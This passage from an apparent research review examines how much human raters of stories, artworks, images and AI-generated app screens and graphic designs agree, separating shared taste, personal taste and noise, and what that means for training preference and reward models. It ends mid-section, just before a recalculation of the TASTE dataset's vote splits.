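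On one of the three days, removing hurried workers raised the average coherence score for human stories from 3.92 to 4.33 but barely changed the enjoyment score, which went from 3.73 to 3.67. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that careless reading distorts some judgments more than others.

As precautions when building HANNA, Chhun and colleagues rejected ratings made in under 30 seconds and asked workers to name the first character mentioned. Even so, the average of three workers' ratings had a reliability of between 0.28 (for surprise) and 0.56 (for complexity). By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single worker's reliability was only about 0.11 to 0.30. Three of the workers supplied more than 78% of all the ratings, so HANNA's results mostly reflect their judgments.

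Random clicking can hide a preference but can't reverse it. If 42% of raters choose at random and the rest prefer the human story 90% of the time, the human story still wins 73% of comparisons. So random clicking can't explain why non-experts rated AI stories 1.2 points higher for creativity. But a hurried reader could use a shortcut, such as rewarding long stories or impressive words. Non-experts gave higher scores to stories with larger vocabularies, which could come from this shortcut or from a real liking for rich language.

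People who prefer easier writing aren't necessarily reading carelessly either. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand, and someone can read a difficult poem closely and still prefer a simple one. To separate taste from carelessness, researchers could measure the actual time between submissions, ask about something near the end of each story, and check whether people who read to the end still prefer the AI stories. They could also ask the same people to rate some of the stories again a few weeks later, since a real taste should be more likely to persist than a hasty guess.

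## Image ratings: shared taste, personal taste and noise

Researchers have already asked people to rate the same pictures twice, which lets them estimate how much of a rating is taste and how much is chance. But models that score images usually learn from only a single score for each picture. One widely used model, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, helped select the training images for the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

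### Whose ratings trained the predictor

LAION is a non-profit that compiles huge sets of images and captions from the web. *LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a predictor that estimates how much people would say they like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION trained several versions and kept a simple one because its top-ranked images looked best to the developers, although other versions predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. LAION then used it to score 2.37 billion images with English captions. About a quarter, or 600 million, scored 5 or more, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained the model on those.

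Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the predictor's own training data to three sources:

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 photographs | 146,372 AI-generated images | 26,730 images from the web |
| Raters | Members of a photo-contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
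| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The predictor learned from one average score per image, which left out how much the contest voters disagreed about each photograph. The other two datasets recorded little disagreement because most images had only one rating. One enthusiast's rating of an AI-generated picture therefore seems to have counted as much in training as the average of 210 votes on a photograph. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings in the second dataset.

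The question also varied across the three groups. The enthusiasts rated each picture by itself, while the contest voters judged photographs against a theme, such as "Skyscape".

### Photographs that divided the voters

Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012), who compiled the contest data for *AVA*, warned that a single average hides how much voters agree. They kept the full spread of votes for each photograph. Among photographs with similar averages, those that voters agreed on tended to have conventional subjects and techniques, while those that divided them were more often edgy or open to interpretation.

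One divisive photograph, entered in a contest called "Faceless", averaged 5.46 out of 10 with a variance of 5.27 (a standard deviation of about 2.3 points). If its votes followed a bell curve, as the votes for most AVA photographs roughly do, about one voter in five gave it 3 or less, one in five gave it 8 or more, and a third gave it 5 or 6. The comments suggest that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. When a model is trained on average scores, this photograph has almost the same label as one that everybody considered ordinary. A high cut-off on the average score therefore favours pictures that few people dislike over those that some people love and others dislike.

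Murray and colleagues reached this finding by looking at examples, and they don't report how often unconventional photographs were divisive. Some of the disagreement may also have been over whether a photograph fitted the contest's theme, since voters disagreed unusually little in contests with no set theme.

### What the predictor favours

To find out which images the predictor scores highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Only 177 of the museum's images reached 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. On WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6. In LAION's own collection, images were more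 likely to pass the 6.5 cut-off if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor judges art by western tastes. The museum's departments do differ enormously:

| Department | Images | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 8% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4% |
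| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0.1% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0% |

But European sculpture and decorative arts did even worse than Islamic art, so much of the gap probably comes from a preference for flat, realistic pictures over photographs of objects. The researchers acknowledge that this may be part of the explanation. Photographs make up about 60% of the training images, which could account for the preference. Measuring the effect of culture alone would require comparing works in the same medium, such as Persian and French paintings of people.

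### Separating taste from noise

AVA's votes show how much people disagreed about a photograph, but not why. The voters on "Faceless" may have had different and lasting tastes, or many of them might have voted differently a week later. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, separated these possibilities by having people rate everything twice. Their method treats each rating as a sum:

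$$\text{rating} = \text{rater's usual level} + \text{shared taste} + \text{personal taste} + \text{noise}$$

The rater's usual level is how generously they score images overall. Shared taste is how much raters in general like the image. Personal taste is how much more or less this rater likes the image than other people do, consistently across both ratings. Noise is whatever changes between the first rating and the second.

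Two correlations give rough estimates of shared taste, personal taste and noise. The correlation between two people's ratings of the same images estimates shared taste, because only shared taste makes their scores rise and fall together. The correlation between one person's ratings of the same images on two occasions reflects both shared and personal taste. Subtracting the first correlation from the second therefore estimates personal taste, and subtracting the second from 1 estimates noise.

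Leder and colleagues had 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces, then rate them again a week later. Half the women followed their own taste, and the other half guessed what people in general would like. In the first group, shared taste accounted for 15.9% of the variation in ratings of the artworks, personal taste for 46.5% and noise for 22.6%. Most of the remainder came from some women giving higher scores overall. For faces, the shared part was 44.7% and the personal part 25.7%. The women's disagreements about abstract art were thus mostly stable, although the correlation of about 0.2 between two raters could easily be mistaken for a sign of carelessness.

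Studies of first impressions use the same logic. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings but at only 0.37 with other people's. For ratings of gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so nearly all the stable variation in those ratings was shared across people.

### A rough split for art, fashion and landscapes

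Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026), in *XPASS-VIS*, collected ratings of three kinds of image from the same 129 people, mostly from Japan and China. Each person spent about 15 hours, spread over up to two weeks, rating some 650 artworks, fashion photographs and short videos of walks through different countries. In each category, 12 items appeared twice. The last three columns of this table apply the subtraction to the published correlations:

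| | Two raters | Same rater, twice | Shared taste | Personal taste | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.24 | 0.57 | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Fashion | 0.19 | 0.58 | 19% | 39% | 42% |
| Landscapes | 0.23 | 0.59 | 23% | 36% | 41% |

For art, about a quarter of the variation is shared taste, a third is personal taste, and the rest is noise.

The split is rough, partly because the two correlations measure slightly different things. The published agreement between raters is lower when one person scores everything higher than another, but the correlation between one person's own ratings is unaffected. Asking people to compare two images would avoid the problem. If such differences in generosity account for 13% of the variation, as they did for the artworks in Vienna, the shared part rises to about 28% and the personal part falls to about 29%.

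The noise estimate is probably too low. Hayashi and colleagues removed 16 of the original 145 raters for unreliable answers, and one reason for removal was giving very different scores to the repeated items. Some of the remaining raters may also have remembered their first answers. Twelve repeats per category are enough to estimate the average consistency of the 129 remaining raters, but far too few to measure any one rater's consistency.

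Even so, the noise is almost twice as large as in the Vienna study. The women in Vienna looked through all the images before rating any and answered one question about each. The XPASS-Vis raters answered ten questions about each item, so some of them may have been tired.

The split between shared and personal taste also depends on which images people see. Leder and colleagues point out that personal taste can look larger than it is when the images are all about equally appealing, because raters then have few obvious differences to agree on, so they chose artworks that varied widely. Two outputs from one model for the same prompt are usually more alike than a Renaissance portrait and a minimalist canvas, so shared taste probably explains even less of the choice between two such outputs.

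### Liking for abstract art

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets along with XPASS-Vis to examine what personal taste consists of. The main source on art was *LAPIS* (Maerten, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which 552 people recruited through Prolific scored 11,723 artworks from 0 to 100, with an average of 24 people scoring each. Figurative works scored higher than abstract ones, and raters disagreed slightly more about the abstract works. The LAION predictor's low scores for abstract paintings may therefore partly reflect a preference that many people have.

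Higashi subtracted each rater's average and each artwork's average from the LAPIS scores, and 62% of the variation remained. The remainder includes both personal taste and noise. Maerten and colleagues describe no repeat ratings, so the two can't be separated as they can for XPASS-Vis.

At least some of the residual is stable taste. Higashi split the artworks into two halves and calculated how much higher each rater scored abstract art than figurative art in each half. The two differences correlated at 0.96, so people who favoured abstract art in one half almost always favoured it in the other.

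Individual ratings can be unstable even with a correlation this high, because the typical rater scored about 240 works in each half, enough for most of the noise to cancel out. Based on these numbers, the preference for abstract or figurative art probably accounts for only about a tenth of the 62%. Many raters finished in about an hour, so the result provides little evidence about whether their taste would be the same a year later.

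Higashi also estimated which visual features raised or lowered each person's scores. Raters differed most in how much they preferred figurative to abstract art. The group as a whole leaned towards figurative art, but 28% of raters leaned towards abstract art, so the average score misrepresents the direction of their preference. These raters were part of a continuous spread of preferences with a single peak near neutral, rather than a separate group.

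This share can differ between groups of raters, even for the same paintings. The XPASS-Vis raters scored 2,345 of the same artworks, and only 3.1% of these raters had preferences that ran against the group's overall, compared with 9.6% in LAPIS. Higashi showed that the difference doesn't come from the smaller number of raters or ratings. It could come from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale, but two samples aren't enough to tell.

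### Reliable averages and individual viewers

As with the panels that scored poems and stories, averaging makes up for low agreement between individuals. If two raters agree at 0.24, as they did on the XPASS-Vis artworks, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of ten raters this reliability:

$$\frac{10 \times 0.24}{1 + 9 \times 0.24} = \frac{2.4}{3.16} \approx 0.76$$

With more raters the figure keeps rising. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, report these reliabilities for two sets of photographs, PARA and EVA, and for part of LAPIS:

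| Images | Raters per image | One rater | Average of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARA photographs | 26 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| EVA photographs | 34 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| LAPIS artworks | 23 | 0.19 | 0.84 |

By the measure in the last column, the EVA photographs look almost as good a source of labels as the PARA photographs, but two people agree less than half as much about an EVA photograph as about a PARA one.

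A reliable average rating may still match few raters' preferences, because averaging cancels personal taste along with noise. Noise is worth removing, but a person's stable liking for seascapes is part of what they would want from an image generator.

The XPASS-Vis figures for art allow an estimate of how much this matters. Suppose someone rates two artworks chosen at random, and we try to predict which will get the higher score. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, correlations of 0.24 between people and 0.57 within a person give these success rates:

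| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| One other person's ratings | 58% |
| The average of ten other people | 64% |
| The average of an unlimited number of people | 66% |
| The same person's earlier ratings | 69% |
| Perfect knowledge of the person's stable taste | 77% |

Adding raters beyond the first ten improves the accuracy of predicting one person's choices by only about two percentage points. Knowing that person's own taste could add another eleven. The remaining 23% of pairs are unpredictable because the person's answers change from one occasion to the next. A reward model that had learned the average preference perfectly would be wrong about one viewer's choice a third of the time, and about a third of those errors would come from ignoring personal taste.

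In the XPASS-Vis data, Higashi found that an artwork's average score correlated at 0.48 with the ratings of people left out of the average. This is close to the calculation's prediction of about 0.44 for that number of raters. The small gap would be expected if differences in how generously people rate had made their agreement look too low.

Average ratings of photographs also agree far more closely than individual ratings do. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* repeatedly split its raters into two random halves and found that the halves' average beauty ratings correlated at 0.976. But the correlation between two individuals averaged 0.40. Only about 15% of people had an average correlation with the others above 0.5, about 5% were below 0.2, and a few people's ratings went against the majority's.

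A model needs some of a person's own ratings to predict their personal taste, and researchers build personal models of design taste the same way. In LAPIS, artworks' average ratings correlated at 0.44 with a new person's ratings. When Higashi's model was given 100 of that person's ratings, its predictions for other artworks correlated at 0.57 with the person's actual ratings. Among the XPASS-Vis raters, whose tastes were more alike, 100 ratings raised the correlation only from 0.48 to 0.51.

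Facts about a person are a poor substitute for their ratings. Maerten and colleagues found that a model predicted LAPIS scores much less accurately when they withheld the raters' interest in art. This may not mean that interest in art shapes taste, because they trained and tested the model on the same people, and a precise interest score could have identified individual raters. When they tested their models on people who weren't in the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual scores fell from about 0.70 to 0.28.

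## Twenty designers comparing the same app screens

Most preference datasets have one to three votes per pair, too few to show whether people were evenly divided or nearly unanimous. *DesignPref* has 20 votes per pair. The researchers took 100 descriptions of mobile app screens and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write the code for four versions of each. Pairing the versions of each screen gave 600 pairs, and 20 designers each judged all of them.

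The designers saw the description and two screens side by side, and answered "A much better", "A better", "B better" or "B much better", with no option for a tie. The instructions told them to follow their personal preferences and to ignore placeholder text and images that had failed to load. If both screens were flawed, they were to pick the one they would rather start fixing. Some answers may therefore record which screen is easier to repair rather than which looks better.

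*DesignPref* describes the raters as professionals with at least a year's experience. The revised version of *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, a follow-up that uses the same choices, describes a wider range, from students who had taken one design course to people in design-related jobs. The task took about 90 minutes, or nine seconds per pair, which allows little more than a first impression, even for app screens. Haste and uneven experience may explain some of the disagreement.

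### A typical vote of 15 to 5

With 20 voters it is possible to say what kind of vote the designers' average agreement of 62.4% (an alpha of 0.248) represents. If *k* designers choose one screen and the rest choose the other, the share of designer pairs who agree is

$$\frac{k(k-1)+(20-k)(19-k)}{380}$$

If the designers split 15 to 5 on a pair of screens, two designers picked at random agree 60.5% of the time. With a 16 to 4 split, they agree 66.3% of the time. The average agreement is therefore about what we would see if every pair of screens split the designers 15 to 5.

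The actual votes varied widely. In 106 of the 600 pairs, the designers split 11 to 9 or 10 to 10. If they had all chosen at random, about 298 pairs would have been that close.

*DesignPref* also reports that 28.5% of comparisons had a disagreement rate of "96% or more", but doesn't define the rate. It is probably the number of designer pairs who disagreed, as a percentage of the maximum possible. That maximum is 100 of the 190 pairs, reached when the vote is 10 to 10. The rate can't be a share of all 190 pairs, because that share never exceeds 53%. A vote of 12 to 8 produces 96 disagreeing pairs, while 13 to 7 produces only 91, so on this reading 28.5% of comparisons split the designers 12 to 8 or closer. Guessing would put 74% of comparisons in that range, so the reported figure is much less alarming than it sounds.

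Other designers also agree only moderately about interfaces. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), professional designers rated screens from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, and their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.328 for colour to 0.431 for layout. The closest figure for *DesignPref* that also counts near misses as partial agreement is 0.265, though rating single screens is a different task from choosing between two versions of one screen.

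### Forms and login screens

Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, which corresponds to a vote of about 17 to 3. Lists, phone dialers and search screens came next, at 66% to 68%. Agreement was only 54% to 57% for login screens, media players, camera screens and terms-and-conditions pages, which corresponds to a vote of about 14 to 6.

*DesignPref* suggests that designers agree more about structured screens with a clear main action and less about visually complex ones. Login screens don't fit this pattern, because they have a simple structure and an obvious main action but low agreement. The generated login screens may have looked so alike that designers had little reason to prefer one over another. Screen types with more "much better" answers also had more agreement (a correlation of 0.77), which gives some support to this explanation, since we would expect that result if versions differed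 more for some types than for others. The 100 descriptions were spread over 20 types, so each type's figure is based on only about five descriptions, and the order of the types could easily change with a new set.

### One designer's "much better"

The designers used the four-step scale very differently. One designer answered "much better" for 1 of 600 pairs (0.17%), and another for 562 (93.67%). The second designer supplied about 19% of all the "much better" answers in the dataset.

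The designers' alpha for exact answers is only 0.104, and even that includes agreement about which screen was better. Two designers gave the same answer 38.6% of the time and chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, so when they chose the same screen, they also agreed on the strength of preference in about 62% of cases (38.6 / 62.4). Three quarters of answers expressed the milder preference, so two people choosing strengths at random in those proportions would agree 63% of the time (0.755² + 0.245²). How strongly one designer preferred a screen is therefore almost no help in predicting how strongly another designer who chose it did.

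The strength labels still give some information about which screen most designers preferred. Strong choices matched the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for mild ones. Strength may also predict whether people will repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers and later judged some of the pairs again. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time if they had first said "much better" and 58.6% if they had said "slightly better", but with only 75 repeated comparisons, the gap could be due to chance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that stronger labels in HelpSteer3, another dataset of judged chatbot answers, better predict which side a further annotator will take. This does not establish that the steps of the scale are equally far apart.

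Developers who train on strength labels often assume that the steps between labels are roughly equal. Lambert describes how Meta trained Llama 2's reward model to leave a wider gap between two scores when the preference was stronger, then dropped the method for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. This method, if applied to pooled answers from *DesignPref*, would treat the same label from two designers as equally strong preferences, even when it was one designer's routine answer and the other's rarest.

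Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose comparing preference strengths only within groups, such as one annotator's own answers, so that "much better" means "stronger than this person's other preferences". This removes the problem of annotators having different thresholds, but it yields little information when a designer gives the same strength 99% of the time. When they tested the method on text, using strengths that annotators had stated, the gain was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

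### Reasons for the closest votes

The researchers invited the designers back to explain their choices on the 106 closest pairs. Thirteen returned and wrote 1,378 explanations, which GPT-5 helped to group into themes. Both sides cared about readable layouts and obvious controls, but they weighed four things differently:

- **Density.** Some designers wanted a calm screen with a few options. Others preferred pricing or support pages that showed more at once.
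- **Light or dark style.** Some found light, neutral themes legible and trustworthy, while others found dark or saturated ones more premium. A screen inviting users to upgrade their subscription divided the designers evenly over this.
- **Decoration.** On a screen from a Bible app, some liked the warmth of the imagery and others preferred a plainer, more useful layout.
- **Prominence of actions.** Some wanted a camera screen with one clear capture button. Others thought such sparse screens underpowered and wanted modes and filters in view.

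These differences in taste are believable, but the method would probably have found some even if many of the choices had been whims. GPT-5 received the explanations from both sides of each pair and had to describe the trade-off between them. The designers could also see their earlier choice while writing their explanations. They kept it 92.7% of the time, which shows that they could defend the choice but doesn't show that they would make it again without a reminder. Some struggled to explain a choice beyond calling one screen "nicer".

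No designer judged the same pair twice without seeing their first answer, so the disagreement can't be separated into personal taste and noise, as it was for paintings using repeated ratings. A better test is whether a designer's choices on some screens predict their choices on others, which would show that the choices follow some pattern.

### A designer's own labels against everyone's

*DesignPref* runs a version of this test with UIClip, a small model that scores a screenshot against a description. The researchers trained a separate copy for each designer on 360 of that designer's choices and tested it on 120 other pairs. They also trained one copy on all 20 designers' choices. The table gives average accuracy at predicting individual designers:

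| Model | Designers' labels used | Correct screen | Exact answer of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIClip | None | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| UIClip | 360, mixed from all designers | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| UIClip | 7,200, from all designers | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| UIClip | 360, the designer's own | 60.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | None | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 | Eight similar pairs, with the designer's own answers | 58.9% | 38.5% |

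Predictions based on a designer's own labels matched that designer's preferred screen 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for predictions based on 20 times as many pooled labels. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects stable taste. But the difference is only about three of the 120 test pairs per designer, and the paper gives no margin of error. The test pairs also come from only 20 descriptions, because all the pairs from one description had to stay together.

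The personal models' lead also depends on a small detail of training: their target gap between scores was 10% larger for "much better" answers. Without this adjustment, their accuracy was 57.2%, slightly below that of the pooled model, which did use the strength of preferences. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to raise accuracy by three points, so some of the lead may be luck.

The personal models predicted the exact answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 41.2% using pooled labels. The personal models also did worse than always answering "B better", which would be right about 39% of the time.

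The results also don't show that pooling fails because tastes differ. The 7,200 pooled labels are 20 votes on each of the same 360 pairs, so the pooled model was trained on no more screens than the personal ones were. It also learned the group's taste poorly. Across strong and mild choices combined, a designer sided with the majority about 69.5% of the time. A model that always predicted the majority's favourite would therefore be about 12 points more accurate than the pooled model and 9 points more accurate than the personal ones, without using any information about the individual. A better way of learning from pooled labels could improve accuracy more than personalisation did here. Zhu and Hirsch, working with graphic designers, recommend pooling.

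### Learning a taste from eight comparisons

Few users would judge 360 pairs before using an app. The follow-up study therefore asks for eight, and represents a new user as a weighted mixture of the designers who have already judged many screens. Every designer *d* starts with the same weight. After each answer, the weights change according to Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new weight}(d) \propto \text{old weight}(d) \times P(\text{answer} \mid d)$$

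Suppose there are only two earlier designers, and the new user gives an answer that the first would give 80% of the time and the second 40% of the time. Their weights change from one half each to two thirds and one third. The system then calculates which pair should most reduce its uncertainty about whom the user resembles, and shows that pair next. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds similar pairs in the dataset and averages the designers' answers, giving more weight to designers who resemble the user.

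The researchers tested this by treating each of the 20 designers in turn as the new user. Before that person gave any answers, the other designers' pooled labels predicted their choices 61.1% of the time. Eight answers from the new user raised the accuracy to about 62%, or 12 points above chance, but 11 of those points came from the other designers' labels. The pooled labels alone also did slightly better than the personal models in *DesignPref*, so that study's weak pooled result seems to have come largely from how its model used the labels.

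A trial with 12 new designers looks more favourable to personalisation. Each designer wrote a short description of their taste and judged eight pairs. GPT-5.2 then used the description to generate 16 screens for each of 20 requests, and the mixture model picked one screen per request. The designers compared its picks with those of three simpler systems and preferred them 60.35% of the time. The strongest of the three, in which GPT-5.2 chose from the same 16 screens using only the written description, won 50.9% of its comparisons.

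The paper attributes the advantage to the eight answers, but the mixture model also had labels from 20 earlier designers, which the rival didn't have. The trial didn't include a version that used those labels and ignored the new user's answers. Given the earlier test, such a version might have done nearly as well.

*GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected richer feedback by having twelve designers choose one of eight generated screens and edit it, in four rounds for each of two apps. In blind comparisons afterwards, the designers chose screens from the system adapted with this feedback over the original system's 61.5% of the time. The adapted system did better for eight designers, tied for three and did worse for one. A separate scoring model trained on the same feedback ranked the screen a designer had chosen above a rejected one 64.7% of the time when predicting each round from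 earlier ones, and 59.6% of the time on a fixed set of screens.

These results are similar to those of the eight-comparison study, but the question was different. Lee and colleagues asked which screen better fitted the app's existing design, so a designer could choose a screen without liking it. Some designers also said that, while working, they picked whichever candidate would be easiest to fix. Even so, of two people who started from the same learning app, one steered it towards a light theme and the other towards a dark green header.

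All these methods assume that users have preferences to discover. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, found that people often formed preferences only when something prompted them to. Ten people who reviewed the same generated interfaces asked for 332 changes. When shown the same pie chart of a budget, one person wanted to click into the slices, another wanted a plain list, and a third had no use for the proportions. In a three-day trial, three people became more consistent in how they wanted the system to ask them questions, but their preferences about the interfaces did not become stable enough to reuse. Three people are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but if tastes in interfaces take more than three days to form, eight comparisons on the first day may record preferences that the user hasn't yet settled on.

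## Ten designers judging graphic design on nine criteria

The designers in *DesignPref* gave one verdict per pair of screens, so two designers who disagreed may have been judging different qualities, such as lettering and colour. Zhu and Hirsch collected separate judgments of such qualities for TASTE, their graphic-design dataset. They conclude that designers share a weak common taste, and that developers should therefore pool designers' labels.

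Four image models (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) produced logos, posters, flyers, social-media posts and similar work from written briefs. Ten professional designers with 4 to 10 years' experience judged the results in two panels of five. The style panel read what each design was for and how it should feel, then judged overall preference, mood, colour harmony, typographic craft and visual hierarchy (how well a design guides the eye to what matters most). The accuracy panel read a literal description of the layout, then judged overall preference and whether the requested colours, arrangement and wording appeared.

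Each criterion had its own 80 briefs. For each brief, the designers compared the four images in pairs, with no ties allowed, and the researchers turned each designer's choices into a ranking. The designers spent about 20 seconds on each comparison after reading the brief, roughly twice as long as the designers in *DesignPref*.

None of the 3,600 rankings came from circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone choosing at random would make circular choices on 62.5% of briefs. The designers may have been very consistent, or the interface may have skipped comparisons whose answers followed from earlier ones, since the designers continued only "until their ranking was settled".

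### Three tests against random raters

Before training a model, Zhu and Hirsch check whether the rankings contain more agreement than five people ranking at random would produce. They use three measures:

- **Mean Kendall's tau.** Five designers form ten pairs. The researchers calculate tau for each pair and average the ten results.
- **Majority size.** For any two images, the larger side has three, four or five of the five votes.
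- **Majority cycles.** Random raters would produce at least one cycle on 21.1% of briefs.

Every criterion easily beat chance on at least one of the first two measures. But with 80 briefs per criterion, even weak agreement is easy to detect. The last row of this table gives the results expected from random raters:

| Criterion | Panel | Mean tau | Two designers agree | Briefs with a cycle, of 80 |
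|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered typography (correct wording) | Accuracy | 0.224 | 61% | 5 |
| Spatial accuracy | Accuracy | 0.182 | 59% | 12 |
| Overall preference | Accuracy | 0.163 | 58% | 12 |
| Overall preference | Style | 0.159 | 58% | 12 |
| Mood and tone | Style | 0.147 | 57% | 10 |
| Colour accuracy | Accuracy | 0.144 | 57% | 9 |
| Visual hierarchy | Style | 0.128 | 56% | 7 |
| Typographic craft | Style | 0.119 | 56% | 6 |
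| Colour harmony | Style | 0.103 | 55% | 11 |
| Random raters | | 0 | 50% | 17 |

On average, two designers put a pair of images in the same order 57.6% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the app screens in *DesignPref*.

The larger side averaged 74.1% of the designers' votes, about 5 percentage points more than the 68.75% expected from random raters (0.625 × 60% + 0.3125 × 80% + 0.0625 × 100%). The paper makes the difference look like 12 points because it gives 62.5% as the figure for random raters, which is how often they would split three to two, not the average size of their majority. The statistical tests used the correct distribution, so this error doesn't change their results.

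Majority size also adds little independent evidence, because the average tau of 0.152 can be calculated from how often each split occurred. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

### Correct wording and harmonious colour

Designers agreed most about whether an image contained the right words and least about whether its colours worked together. For the two typography criteria, tau was 0.224 for whether the requested text appeared correctly, but only 0.119 for the choice of font, spacing and size. Different panels judged these two criteria, but their taus for overall preference were almost the same (0.159 and 0.163), which suggests that the gap comes at least partly from the questions. Each tau has a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so the order of neighbouring rows in the table means little.

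Designers can disagree even on a checkable question. For 160 of the briefs, they also marked whether each image contained "hallucinations", elements that the brief hadn't asked for. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.141 in the style panel and 0.165 in the accuracy panel. Some designers marked major hallucinations in 3% of images and others in up to 26%, so they seem to have disagreed partly about what counts as major.

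Narrower questions didn't make designers agree more about style either. In the style panel, overall preference had the highest tau of the five criteria. Separate criteria are useful because they show why an image lost, which a developer needs to know before fixing it. TASTE can't show how often the criteria lead to different verdicts on the same images, because each criterion used different briefs.

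*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. The researchers recruited 28 professionals from Contra, the freelance network that also supplied TASTE's designers. The professionals compared advertising images, brand images, videos, web pages and desktop apps in pairs, and also rated each output from 1 to 5 for following the prompt, usability and visual appeal. In the final stage of the advertising task, two image models scored almost the same for following the prompt (4.00 and 4.03) but differed by almost a point on visual appeal (3.90 and 2.97). A single verdict would show which image lost, but not that its visual appeal was the problem.

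Zhu and Hirsch also compare the designers with people judging other things. They drew random groups of five people and four items from existing datasets and calculated the same measures. Mean tau was 0.144 for types of sushi, 0.216 for popular films and 0.302 for photo-style AI images. Most of the design criteria have a mean tau close to the value for sushi, and only rendered typography has a higher value than films.

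Agreement also depends on how much the items differ, so this doesn't show that taste in design is as personal as taste in sushi. Sea urchin and cucumber rolls are obviously different, while four strong image models working from one brief may produce similar posters. The photo-style images came from models released by 2023, whose quality probably varied more. To compare the fields fairly, researchers would need sets of items that differ by similar amounts, which is hard even to define.

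### Factions that leave no cycles

Designers may show low agreement because they all share a weak preference and each add their own noise, or because they belong to factions with different tastes. Zhu and Hirsch use majority cycles to tell these apart. They expect factions to produce more cycles than random raters and a weak shared preference to produce fewer. All nine criteria had fewer cycles than random raters would produce, so they rule out factions.

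But factions don't generally produce more cycles. Suppose four designers rank the images A, B, C, D and the fifth ranks them D, C, B, A. Of the ten pairs of designers, six agree completely (tau of 1) and four disagree completely (tau of −1), so mean tau is 0.2. This is within the range that Zhu and Hirsch observed. Yet the majority always ranks the images A, B, C, D, so there is never a cycle. Other divided panels give similar results:

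| Panel of five | Mean tau | Briefs with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks at random | 0 | 21% |
| Four agree, one reverses their order | 0.2 | 0% |
| Three agree, two share an unrelated order | 0.4 | 0% |
| Two pairs and one individual, with three unrelated orders | 0.2 | 17% |
| TASTE, range over nine criteria | 0.10–0.22 | 6–15% |

Whenever three of the five designers share the same ranking, they decide every vote, so no cycle is possible. Even a panel split into three factions has fewer cycles than a random panel if the factions' tastes are unrelated. Factions produce more cycles than chance would only when their rankings are rotations of one another, as with the three raters who ranked posters A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.

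Across all nine criteria, 84 of 720 briefs had a cycle, compared with about 152 expected from random raters. The designers were therefore not ranking at random, and rotating factions of similar size can't have been common. The low rate also means that a single ranking can describe the majority's choices on most briefs, but it doesn't show whether the minority disagreed because of noise or a different taste.

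To look for factions, researchers should check whether the same designers side with each other across many briefs. Zhu and Hirsch come close to this by identifying the two designers who agree least on each criterion. In the style panel, one designer is in that pair on all five criteria and never in the pair that agrees most. If the five designers were interchangeable, this would happen to one of them by chance less than 1% of the time. In the accuracy panel, one designer is in the least-agreeing pair on three of four criteria, but that would happen by chance about 75% of the time.

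The style panel's outlier looks like a milder version of the fifth designer in the example, though a careless designer could show the same pattern. Random clicking would give an average tau of about zero with the other designers, and the opposite taste would give a negative one. A stable taste unrelated to theirs could also give a tau near zero, and only repeated judgments would distinguish it from random clicking. Zhu and Hirsch suggest giving such designers less weight in training or collecting a second round of judgments. The second round should be collected before any weights are reduced, because giving a consistent minority less weight would discount real preferences.

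### A benchmark that includes the rater's own vote

Zhu and Hirsch also trained a model on TASTE and compared it with a single-rater ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as one designer's accuracy against the other four. But their formula divides the number of votes on the larger side by five, so it counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority they are compared with. This makes the ceiling too high. Five designers tossing coins would score 68.75% on average by the same formula.

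The reported vote splits are enough to recalculate the figure:

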